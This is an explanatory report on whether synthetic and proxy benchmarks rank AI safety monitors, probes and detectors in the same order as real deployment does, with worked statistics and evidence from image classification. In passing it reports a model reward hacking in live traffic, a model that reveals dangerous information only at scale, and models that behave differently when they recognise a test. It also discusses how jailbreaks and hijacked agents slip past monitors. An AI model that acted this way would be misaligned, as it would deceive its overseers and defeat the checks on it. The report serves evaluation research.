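# Do proxy and simulated benchmarks rank AI safety methods as real-world use does?

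## What does it mean for a benchmark to rank safety methods correctly?

A safety benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare methods for making AI systems safer or finding their faults. These methods include monitors that check a system's traffic for misuse, auditing tools that search a model for hidden faults, reward models whose scores guide a model's training, and training recipes. The benchmark scores each method and ranks the methods by score. People then act on the ranking, usually by deploying the top method. For that purpose, the ranking is correct if the methods would rank in the same order in real use.

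Suppose a company runs a chat assistant and wants a monitor that flags users who seek help with cyberattacks. It has several candidates but no real examples to test them on, so it uses prompts written by a language model. The results show which monitor is best on those prompts, but the company still has to decide whether to use that monitor with its customers.

Researchers build benchmarks to inform this choice. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares 14 prompted monitors, which are language models given instructions, and two guard models, which are classifiers for unsafe text. The prompted monitors differ in what they see and what they rate. The baseline reads only the current message, a "sequential" monitor reads the whole conversation up to that point, and a variant of the sequential monitor reads the same conversation but rates only the assistant's actions. The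 starting material comes from other benchmarks, and the language model Gemma 4 wrote everything else. The paper therefore corrects known defects, such as empty tool outputs, and reruns three of the configurations on eight other models to see whether the results depend on Gemma being both writer and monitor. These checks are sensible, but a monitor could pass all of them and still rank lower on real conversations.

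### Why safety work relies on proxies

Testing every candidate on real traffic is hard because the harms are rare. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. One misbehaviour they tracked, a form of reward hacking (earning credit without doing the task as intended), turned up about 35 times per 100,000 in the traffic of GPT-5.4. Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 3 per 100,000. At the threshold rate, finding 200 examples would mean going through more than six million conversations. These figures are for misbehaviour by the model. Misuse by its users may be more or less common, but the calculation is the same. Comparing methods is harder still, because in a sample with 20 harmful cases, a monitor that catches 85% of them catches only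 one more than a monitor that catches 80%.

Some harms do not appear in small samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a model that answers safely throughout a small beta test but reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

Real conversations are also private. Williams and colleagues could use them because they work at OpenAI, and even they used only de-identified conversations from users who allow their data to improve the models. An academic group with a new monitor has no such access. Even with access, a person or a model must judge which conversations were harmful (Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking), so a method's measured performance on real conversations is still an estimate.

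Some failures are too dangerous to allow, even to test a safety method. For example, a developer cannot let an AI agent sabotage a power station to learn which monitor would have noticed. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem in healthcare and robotics, where trying out a decision rule live is expensive and potentially dangerous. Safety researchers often avoid this problem by using a model organism, a model they deliberately train to have a known fault, to see which tools find or fix that fault.

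### Proxies, simulations and real traffic

A proxy benchmark is a test whose data or score stands in for real use. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), for instance, tests monitors on 3,010 annotated cases in three categories: safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias, and specification gaming, in which a model follows the literal wording of a task but defeats its purpose. It pairs a benign case with a misbehaving one for each request, so about half the cases are bad. This split makes comparison efficient, but it is far from the base rate, the share of real cases that are harmful.

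A proxy is a simulated benchmark when its builders generate the users, tools, events or environment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* is one, because a language model wrote its conversations.

Both stand in for the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs and situations that arise in real use. For the company's assistant, this means everything its customers type, in the proportions they type it. Williams and colleagues analysed a filtered sample from such a distribution, which left out business customers, programmers' access through the API, and conversations with attached files.

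Production-like data lie in between, because their builders imitate real traffic or derive data from it without drawing a sample. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, as a defence against cyber misuse. It tests them on long prompts, multi-turn conversations and attackers who adapt to the defence, all of which matter in production. Existing probe designs performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long, a weakness that a benchmark made only of short prompts would have missed.

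The strength of the evidence from a comparison depends on which of these kinds of data it compares. A study that ranks monitors on synthetic prompts and again on a sample of live traffic directly tests whether the benchmark ranks them as real use would. If the study uses production-like data instead of live traffic, agreement is encouraging, but the step from that data to real use remains untested. Agreement between two proxies is weaker evidence still, because both may leave out the same thing. For example, two sets of short prompts could rank a group of probes identically and both miss the probes' trouble with long inputs.

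### Scores, order and winner

A benchmark can rank methods correctly even if its scores are wrong. If it overstates the share of harm that every monitor catches in use by ten percentage points, a team that believes the scores will underestimate its risk but still install the right monitor. A benchmark may also misorder the lower half of the list and still put the right method on top. Fu and colleagues measure these properties separately when they test ways of choosing a decision rule from recorded data, using absolute error for the scores, rank correlation for the order, and regret for the choice.

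Kendall's tau is a common measure of rank correlation. One takes every possible pair of methods and counts the pairs that the two lists order alike and the pairs that they order oppositely. With n methods there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

τ = (pairs ordered alike − pairs ordered oppositely) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The score is 1 when the two lists fully agree and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. When the second list comes from real use, each pair of methods that the lists order differently is a rank reversal, meaning that method A beats method B on the benchmark but loses to it in real use.

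Selection regret is the real performance that a team loses by deploying the benchmark's winner instead of the best method. If v is a method's real performance, then

regret = (highest v among the candidates) − (v of the benchmark's winner).

Suppose a benchmark ranks five monitors A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst, and consider two possible orders in real use. To quantify the regret, suppose the best monitor in real use catches 90% of harmful conversations, the next 80%, and so on down to 50%.

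| Order in real use | Reversed pairs | Kendall's tau | Team deploys | Best in real use | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B A C E D | A–B, D–E (2 of 10) | (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6 | A | B | 10 points |
| A B E D C | C–D, C–E, D–E (3 of 10) | (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4 | A | A | 0 points |

The team chooses wrongly in the case with the higher tau. Tau counts a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as a swap at the top, but the team uses only the top. Some variants correct for this. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) uses weights that shrink down the list, and in one example with four items, swapping the first two adds sixteen times as much distance between the rankings as swapping the last two.

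Tau also doesn't reflect the size of the gaps. If B caught 90% and A caught 89%, the first row's tau would still be 0.6, but choosing A over B would lower the catch rate by one point instead of ten. A company may also be able to avoid this mistake by testing the benchmark's top few monitors in live use. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports plain regret and also the smallest regret among the n candidates with the highest scores. In the first row, that figure is zero for n = 2 because B is second on the benchmark, so a careful live trial of the top two monitors would find the right one.

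With only five methods, a benchmark can also reach a fairly high tau by chance. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 have a tau of 0.6 or more against any fixed list, so a benchmark that ordered the methods at random would do that well about 12% of the time.

Larger comparisons have a different weakness, which is that overall agreement can be high even when the judges disagree about the best systems. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) compares how a language model and human assessors ranked 75 systems in a search contest. The two rankings agreed with a tau of 0.89 overall but only 0.51 among the top 20 systems, where they disagreed on about one pair in four. The language model ranked the humans' top system sixth, and its own top choice was fifth in the human ranking, so the overall tau would have been little help in choosing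 a system. Clarke and Dietz point out that very weak systems inflate the overall figure because any judge can tell them from good ones. They also grant that the human assessors covered only 27 queries, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

Ranking methods by real performance requires reducing that performance to a single number. But a monitor has both a false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, and a false negative rate, the share of harmful cases it misses. Two companies that weigh these errors differently may have different best monitors on the same traffic, so a benchmark's order can be right only for a particular weighting.

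### Ranking methods and ranking models

Much of the evidence on whether rankings carry over concerns finished models. Williams and colleagues, for example, forecast whether particular misbehaviours would become more or less common from one GPT-5 release to the next. Such forecasts help a developer decide on a release, but they are only indirect evidence about the methods used to make the model, because two releases can differ in their data, training recipe, size and much else. If the newer model deceives users less, both in the test and in use, the test has ranked the models correctly, but the result doesn't show which change in training reduced the deception.

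Methods do sometimes get credit for gains they didn't cause. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on evaluation in machine learning, describes an example from deep metric learning, where researchers train networks to judge how similar two things are. Newer methods seemed to bring steady gains, but when other researchers compared them using the same network architecture and tuning budget, the best methods barely differed. Most of the apparent progress had come from better underlying networks and unequal tuning.

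Ranking methods, then, requires varying the method and keeping everything else fixed. The monitoring benchmark does something similar by running the same three configurations on several language models. If reading the whole conversation helps on nearly all of them, the advantage probably comes from the method. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) make a similar distinction for image classifiers. Earlier studies had mostly taken models already trained on ImageNet and tested them on new pictures. Salaudeen and Hardt instead trained each architecture from scratch on a different collection, with equal tuning budgets, so their comparison tests the architecture rather than one trained copy of it.

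Rankings of safety methods could also be less stable than evidence from rankings of models suggests. The models compared in one study often span several years of progress, and large gaps in performance are more likely than small ones to persist when the data changes. Competing safety methods applied to the same model may differ much less.

### External validity

External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. In machine learning, Liao and colleagues use the term for the link between a test and the broader task it is meant to represent. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) breaks that link into steps, each with its own assumptions. For a monitor, the first step is from the benchmark's sample to fresh data of the same kind. The sample must be large enough, and the monitor's makers must not have trained on it. Next,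 the result must hold on other relevant benchmarks, and then for the task itself, which is catching misuse. The last step is from performance to a decision, and it requires a score that reflects what the company values. A failure at any one step can invalidate the whole inference.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that in image classification the inference is much safer for rankings than for scores. Moritz Hardt, one of the two researchers behind *ImageNot*, takes a similar view in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. He calls model rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks, because accuracy figures change from one dataset to the next while the order of the models tends to stay the same. His main evidence is repeated tests of ImageNet's rankings on other image collections. Synthetic text provides a little more support. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark built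 on library cataloguing, ranked 24 embedding models (models that turn text into lists of numbers) in much the same order as two collections of natural text did. On most of the tasks, the agreement met a standard set in advance. But *SHELF* compares models rather than safety methods, and the natural collections are themselves benchmarks, not real-world use.

Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, argue that systems that top leaderboards routinely disappoint in practice. They cite the coding agent Devin, which had impressive test results but got stuck in loops on complex problems. This is good evidence against taking scores at face value. It does not count against Hardt's claim, because a top-ranked system that disappoints may still be better than everything it beat, and Chowdhury and Kumar do not report how the runners-up performed in practice.

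Hardt writes that the stable rankings of the ImageNet years do not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking of language models, where merely adding weak models can change the order at the top. Salaudeen and Hardt also warn against applying their result to other uses of benchmarks. Safety methods also face users who are trying to get past them, which the image classifiers in these studies did not. Hardt's view is therefore a hypothesis when applied to safety methods. It predicts that a monitor will catch a different share of harm on live traffic than it did on synthetic prompts, but will mostly keep its rank relative to other monitors.

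## How can moving to real data reverse the order of two methods?

Hardt's hypothesis allows every monitor's score to change on live traffic, as long as the order survives. A little algebra shows what that requires. Let s be a method's score on the benchmark, r its score in real use, and e = r − s the change between them. For two methods A and B,

r(A) − r(B) = [s(A) − s(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)].

The left side is A's lead in real use. The first bracket is A's lead on the benchmark, and the second is the difference between the two methods' changes. If all methods fall by the same amount, the second bracket is zero and the order stays the same, however large the fall. The order reverses only if A falls more than B by an amount larger than A's lead on the benchmark.

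If one method leads another by enough on the benchmark, it will also lead in real use. Suppose every method's score changes by an amount within d of some common value. The changes of any two methods then differ by at most 2d, so when the benchmark gap is above 2d, the same method leads in real use. For example, if all the monitors lose between 17 and 23 points, d is 3, and a monitor that leads another by more than 6 points on the benchmark will also lead it in real use. Selection regret is also at most 2d, because the method that is best in real use did no better on the benchmark than the benchmark's winner, and only the difference between their changes can put it ahead.

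The ranking can stay the same even when the condition fails. If A falls from 90% to 80% while B falls from 85% to 55%, the changes differ by 20 points, much more than the original gap of 5, but A stays ahead because B fell further. In practice, nobody can know d without some real data.

When two methods make the same mistakes, their performance tends to change in similar ways on new data. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) analyses this for image classifiers. Classifier B's lead in accuracy over classifier A is the share of cases that only B gets right minus the share that only A gets right. If A is never right where B is wrong, changing the proportions of the cases cannot put A ahead. Real classifiers come fairly close to this. In every pair drawn from 66 ImageNet models, the weaker model was right where the stronger was wrong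 on fewer than 9% of images, and in about three quarters of the pairs the figure was below 5%.

Mania and Sra also construct a case without this overlap. Three classifiers have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and make their mistakes independently, so the first is right and the second wrong on 18% of cases. Mania and Sra then shift the data by no more, on their measure, than the difference between ImageNet and a later attempt to replicate it. The accuracies become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the first classifier now outperforms the second.

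Two versions of one monitoring prompt probably make mostly the same mistakes, so d is small, but the gap between them may be small too. A probe and a prompted monitor work differently and may fail on different cases, so even a large gap between them is less certain to hold on real data.

### A different mix of cases

Suppose monitor A catches 95% of overt misuse, such as a direct request for malware, but only 40% of subtle misuse, where the user spreads the request over several innocent-looking questions. Monitor B catches 80% of the overt cases and 70% of the subtle ones. If a fraction p of misuse is overt, A catches 40 + 55p percent of all misuse and B catches 70 + 10p percent.

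| Share of misuse that is overt | A catches | B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.5% | 79% |
| Two thirds | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| 30% | 56.5% | 73% |

Each monitor's ability to detect each kind of misuse is the same in every row of the table. The company would still install the wrong monitor if it relied on a benchmark with mostly overt cases and its own users' misuse were mostly subtle.

Actual detectors differ by at least this much. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested several on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The guard model LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests, while PromptGuard 2, another guard model, caught 36.7%. On jailbreaks, which use role-play and similar tricks to get around a model's safety training, PromptGuard 2 caught 48.5% and LlamaGuard caught 28.9%. In a test made only of these two kinds of attack, LlamaGuard would catch more overall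 if plainly harmful requests made up more than about 24% of the cases. Because the prompts come from public datasets, the results don't show whether plainly harmful requests exceed that share in real traffic.

A much smaller change in the mix of short and long attacks reverses the order of two probes that Kramár and colleagues tested for Gemini. A probe that takes a weighted average over the words of a prompt (an attention probe) missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. A probe that uses the highest-scoring words instead (a MultiMax probe) missed 15% of short attacks and 0.4% of long ones, so it catches more attacks overall once about 6% of them are long. But it also flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, while the attention probe flagged none. The researchers made the long prompts by adding code to shorter ones, so this compares a proxy with production-like data rather than real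 production data.

Real use sometimes includes cases that were missing from the training data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that check the record of an AI agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken it over. When the researchers lowered the share of calls to tools familiar from training, the detectors' ranking reversed once that share fell below about 50%. One cause was that a detector had a slot for "unknown tool" that was never used in training, so its response to a new tool was essentially arbitrary. Hiding some tool names at random during training gave the detectors practice with unknown tools and removed most of the reversal.

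### Rare harm

Suppose that on a balanced test like *AutoMonitor-Bench*, where about half the cases are harmful, monitor A catches 95% of harmful cases with a 5% false positive rate, and monitor B catches 80% with a 0.1% false positive rate. A is right on 95% of cases and B on about 90%. The company then runs both on a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its staff can review 2,000 alarms, which they pick at random.

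| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Alarms in total | about 50,000 | about 1,080 |
| Harmful conversations found in review | about 4 | 80 |

B's staff review every alarm and find all 80 harmful conversations that B flagged. A's staff can review only 4% of A's alarms, and they would need to review more than 42,000 alarms to find more than 80 harmful conversations.

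The comparison depends on the two monitors' settings. Most monitors give each conversation a numerical score and raise an alarm above some threshold. If A works this way, the company could raise A's threshold until it produced about as many alarms as B, or review A's highest-scoring alarms first, and A might then do better than B. A fair comparison measures how much harm each monitor catches when both are limited to the number of alarms that staff can handle.

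Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the underlying argument for computer security. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. If π is the base rate, t the share of harmful cases caught and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

When π is tiny, the harmless cases dominate the denominator unless f is tiny as well. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that rate, precision would fall to 58%. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2% even if the detector caught every intrusion, and Axelsson expected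 that staff would have stopped responding to alarms by that point.

His figures were assumptions, but later measurements are at least as unfavourable. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study of a real security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of them, or between 2 and 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason.

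Test sets for AI systems rarely reflect how rare harm is in real use. In eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied the share. A popular score called AUC adds to the problem. It is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, so it does not depend on the base rate and doesn't measure how the detector performs when harm is rare. One of the researchers' own detectors had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for each true one.

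The type of harmless cases also matters. Abbasi and colleagues changed only the share of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks, and that precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. A benchmark full of hard negatives can therefore make a monitor look worse than it would be on ordinary traffic. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same point about defences against impersonation. If one monitor struggles with hard negatives and another with ordinary chat, the choice of harmless cases may decide which ranks first.

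### Noise

Two methods can also swap places when the data haven't changed at all. Suppose A's true accuracy is 90% and B's is 88%, and a team tests each on its own random set of 200 cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference between two such scores, which for this example is

√(0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.88 × 0.12/200) ≈ 0.031.

The true lead of 2 points is about 0.64 standard errors, so B will come out ahead in about 26% of fresh samples. If the team runs the comparison once on the benchmark and once on an equally small sample of real traffic, the two rankings will differ about 39% of the time, even if each monitor's true accuracy is the same on both. A reported reversal between two close methods on small samples is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark is at fault.

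Testing both methods on the same cases makes a wrong ranking less likely, because neither method can benefit from an easier set. Miller shows that how much it helps depends on how strongly the two methods' scores are correlated across cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance of ranking the monitors in the wrong order in this example falls from 26% to about 18%. With separate sets, the team would need roughly 1,300 cases for each monitor to bring that chance below 5%.

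A prompted monitor adds another kind of noise, because it can give different answers to the same case. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of cases. On a coding test with 164 questions, if two language models each solve about half, the gap between their total scores must be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging removes only the prediction noise, so it can't make up for a small or unusual set of cases.

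A benchmark can also provide less evidence than its number of cases suggests. Related questions tend to be easy or hard together, and Miller found that accounting for this roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test, which had 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. A synthetic benchmark with 50 variations on each of 20 scenarios could have the same weakness.

Published rankings often include gaps that are too small to trust. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

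### Tests that are too easy

If every method scores near the top, the gaps between them are small, and by the gap condition even slight differences in how their scores change can reorder them. Fomin trained the same kind of probe on four language models to detect malicious prompts. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, every probe had an AUC above 0.99. Fomin then tested on each dataset in turn, using probes trained only on the others.

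| Language model | AUC, familiar datasets | AUC, left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

The probe on Llama moves from last place to second. Scores differed by at most 0.003 on the easy test, then fell by about 0.08 to 0.17 on the harder one, so almost any order was possible there. The left-out datasets are also proxies, so the table shows how fragile the first ranking was but not which order would hold in deployment.

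Synthetic questions can be too easy in the same way. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, studied systems that look up documents and pass them to a language model to answer a question. On the synthetic questions, all the search settings scored high on a measure of whether the most relevant passages came first, but on most sets of human questions, the setting that retrieved only one passage did clearly worse. The average Kendall's tau between the human and synthetic rankings was 0.08 for this measure, although it was 0.84 for another that compared the wording of the answers.

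### Tuning to the benchmark and picking the luckiest winner

Suppose a developer builds ten versions of a monitor, each with a true accuracy of 88%, and tests each on a separate set of 200 cases. The best of the ten will score about 91.5% on average, because the developer is picking the version with the luckiest sample. It will usually rank above a rival monitor with a true accuracy of 90% that was tested only once. In real use the rival is better, because the chosen version is still only 88% accurate.

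*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents such selection on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Some companies could test many private versions there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could affect scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. In a simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its maker could choose the best of several entries.

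Tuning a method to a benchmark improves its performance mainly on that benchmark. The same researchers trained models on different amounts of data from the arena. A moderate amount raised scores on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, by an estimated 112% in relative terms, but had limited benefit on other tasks. A safety team could unintentionally tune a monitor to a benchmark by rewriting its prompt each time it fails a benchmark case. A competing monitor that nobody had tuned this way would then rank too low.

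To limit the problem, Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, picked the version with the lowest error on one dataset, and reported its error on another dataset with a different mix of prompts. Picking the best start rather than a typical one lowered the reported error by 0.8 percentage points on average. Luck in the starting point is therefore unlikely to explain the 3.9-point gap between the best design and the simplest probe, but it could still decide the order of designs with similar errors.

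### A score or grader that rewards the wrong thing

A benchmark with realistic cases can still rank methods by something other than what the company using them wants. Fomin tested a prompt-injection detector from the company Deepset that caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. A benchmark that scored only the share of attacks caught would rank it at or near the top, though its false alarms would make it useless in a real product.

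Such a score can also favor the wrong version of a method. Fomin tested four versions of a prompt that asked a language model to judge whether a text contained a hidden attack, and they caught between 11% and 93% of the attacks. A developer who looked only at attacks caught would have chosen the version that caught 93%, which told the model to act as a security analyst. That version also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

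Graders can introduce the same error. If a grader marks every refusal as safe, a model that refuses everything will rank above one that refuses only harmful requests. Unlike random mistakes, this error favours one method over another, so it enters the second bracket of the gap equation directly.

### Artefacts of synthetic data

A language model that writes test cases tends to leave regularities in them, such as stock phrases or a typical length. A method that picks up on these can separate harmful from harmless cases without recognising harm. If only one of the two methods does this, it gains an advantage on the generated cases that it loses on real data.

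Abbasi and colleagues found that a trained attack detector could score above or far below another method, AlignmentCheck, depending on the source of its training data. One of their detectors reached an AUC of 0.996 on AgentDojo, a benchmark that supplied records of agents at work, after training on other AgentDojo records. When they instead trained their detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark that a language model generated, none did better than chance on AgentDojo. In each benchmark, surface features such as templates or fixed attack phrases were enough to tell attacks from harmless sessions. AlignmentCheck, a language model instructed to look for actions that the user didn't ask for, scored 0.930 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark. Real sessions would also come from a different source than the training data, although this experiment compared only proxies.

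Human-written collections can have artefacts as well. Six of the datasets in Fomin's collection contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so a probe could score well by recognising the dataset. A simple classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. It is harder to show that the probes relied on this. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to act as shortcuts, the AUC on left-out datasets barely changed, and he does not claim that these features caused the fall in performance.

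A synthetic benchmark may also favour systems built on the model that wrote it. van Elburg and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions and reference answers, and compared the resulting rankings with those from human questions. For systems that differed only in how they searched for documents, the two rankings mostly agreed. For systems built on different language models, including GPT-4o, the rankings often disagreed and were sometimes reversed. The researchers suggest that the benchmark may have favoured GPT-4o's answers because it was written in GPT-4o's style. Another explanation they suggest is that the synthetic questions were simpler and more specific than the human ones. The first group of systems all used the same language model, so any bias towards a style would have affected them about equally and would not have changed their order.

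Two of the four human question sets came from employees' real queries to a working assistant, so this comes closer than most to a test against real use. But the systems answer questions about company documents rather than guard against harm, and the tau values are rough because each ranking has only four or five systems.

In simulations, the model can also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

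### What more data can cure

More cases of the same kind reduce noise. Quadrupling the number of independent cases halves the standard error and shrinks the luckiest entry's advantage. More data also help with one part of the rare-harm problem, measuring a very low false positive rate. Monitor B in the earlier example raises one false alarm per 1,000 harmless cases, so a test with 200 harmless cases would probably show none, and the monitor's precision would look perfect. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-moderation service, deals with this by calculating precision from the pessimistic ends of the confidence intervals. With several thousand harmless cases, those intervals would be much narrower.

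A team can account for a different base rate without a larger test set. Once it knows how often a monitor flags harmful and harmless cases, it can calculate the number of alarms for any base rate it thinks plausible. If the benchmark reports results for each kind of misuse, the team can also correct a wrong mix by reweighting those results to match its own traffic. It still needs an estimate of that traffic, and reweighting cannot add kinds of cases that the benchmark lacks.

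Adding more questions of the same kind does not make an easy test harder. A larger sample may establish that one probe's AUC is 0.999 and another's is 0.996, but it cannot establish that the gap will hold on different data. Extra cases also will not correct a score that ignores false positives or a grader that favours one method, and they give a developer who tunes to the benchmark more material to tune on. New data can help with these problems only if they differ from the old data in the right way, for instance by being harder or coming from a different source.

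Artefacts are the most misleading, because a larger sample makes the wrong answer look more certain. The largest test set in Fomin's study had 27,728 prompts from a source that was also used to train the probe. The probe classified 99.5% of them correctly, with a margin of error below 0.1 percentage points. When Fomin left that source out of training, accuracy on it fell to 79.4%.

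## Where have rankings held or reversed in vision, robotics and other fields?

Researchers in image classification, robotics and seismic processing have often scored the same methods both on a benchmark and on other data, sometimes data from the intended use. Safety research has few such comparisons, so some of the best evidence on when rankings of methods hold comes from these other fields.

### Image classifiers on new test sets

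For years, researchers judged image classifiers by their accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Everyone tuned their models to the same test images, and that tuning might have explained why the leading models ranked highest. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set with the original procedure in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They took photographs uploaded in about the same years from Flickr, a main source of the original images, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new images, a drop equal to roughly five years of progress.

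The order barely changed. The original winner came third and the model in fourth place came first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images, so a team that had picked the original winner would have lost almost nothing. A straight line describes the scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

The slope is above 1, so a model that was 10 points ahead on the old images was about 11 points ahead on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection that the researchers also rebuilt, a 10-point lead grew to about 17 points. If tuning had produced the rankings, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least. Tuning might still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, but that would not affect the order.

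A more likely cause is that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues recorded what share of the workers agreed that a picture showed its category. The models scored about 12 points lower than on the original test set when this share averaged 73%, and 2 points higher on another new set where it averaged 93%. On both new sets, the models' scores followed a straight line when plotted against their original scores, so the choice of images moved accuracy by about 14 points while largely preserving the models' ranking.

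The researchers offer a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose each image has a hardness h, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − h), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If hardness is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The more skilled classifier has the higher accuracy for any μ and σ. With σ = 1, raising the average hardness from 0 to 1 lowers the accuracy of a classifier of skill 1 from 76% to 50%, and that of a classifier of skill 0.5 from 64% to 36%. Recht and colleagues do not claim this is the true explanation. The model describes each classifier with a single number, which would not be adequate for two monitors that are good at catching different kinds of misuse.

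The rebuilt test set was designed to resemble the original closely, so it is a mild test. Salaudeen and Hardt made ImageNot as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping it the same size. Its categories do not overlap with ImageNet's, and software assigned images to categories using their captions, with no human check. A classifier could tell which of the two collections an image came from 97% of the time. The best architecture was right on about 60% of ImageNot's test images, compared with 85% on ImageNet. Yet all nine architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to much later designs, ranked in the same order on both. Their accuracies relative to AlexNet's also matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99. Salaudeen and Hardt already knew the ImageNet order, so they fixed the tuning budget in advance to avoid adjusting the models until that order appeared.

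Shirali and Hardt suggest in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* that scores fall so far on collections like this because ImageNet's builders chose pictures by looking at them, which favours stereotypical examples of each category. Searching by caption brings in more varied pictures. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on a version that Shirali and Hardt rebuilt from captions, but Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the models' ranking was stable there too.

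### Images collected for a practical task

All of these collections consist of pictures from the web, and none samples the data a working system would receive. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, came closer to real use with six datasets that experts had assembled for particular applications. They further trained 19 ImageNet-trained architectures on each dataset and tuned each one extensively. ImageNet accuracy seemed to predict performance well across all 19, but it predicted much less among the models that scored above 70%.

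| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Average gain per 10 points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Proteins in human cells | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

The gains are in points on each task's own measure, scaled from 0 to 100. ImageNet rankings were nearly useless for choosing among the better models on most of these tasks.

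Models had room to improve on the eye disease task, so its small gains can't be explained by the task being so easy that every good model nears the maximum. The winning entry in a public competition on those images scored 0.936, where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians. With extra data and other improvements, Fang and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 0.896, and their ResNet-152, which is more accurate on ImageNet, scored 0.890. Varying the colours and geometry of the training images did help, adding about 0.03 on its own.

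The source of the images may explain why this study's result differs from ImageNot's. Fang and colleagues looked up the 12 datasets behind an earlier finding that ImageNet accuracy transfers well, and all 12 came from the web. The amount of training data may also matter. ImageNot has a million images, while the six practical datasets had between about 3,000 and 46,000 for training, and an architecture that excels with a million examples may have no advantage with a few thousand. Fang and colleagues' experiments do not separate these two explanations. Including weak models can make a ranking look stable, but this is a less likely explanation. VGG-19, which came eighth of the nine architectures on ImageNot, gets more than 70% on ImageNet, so the order held among good models too.

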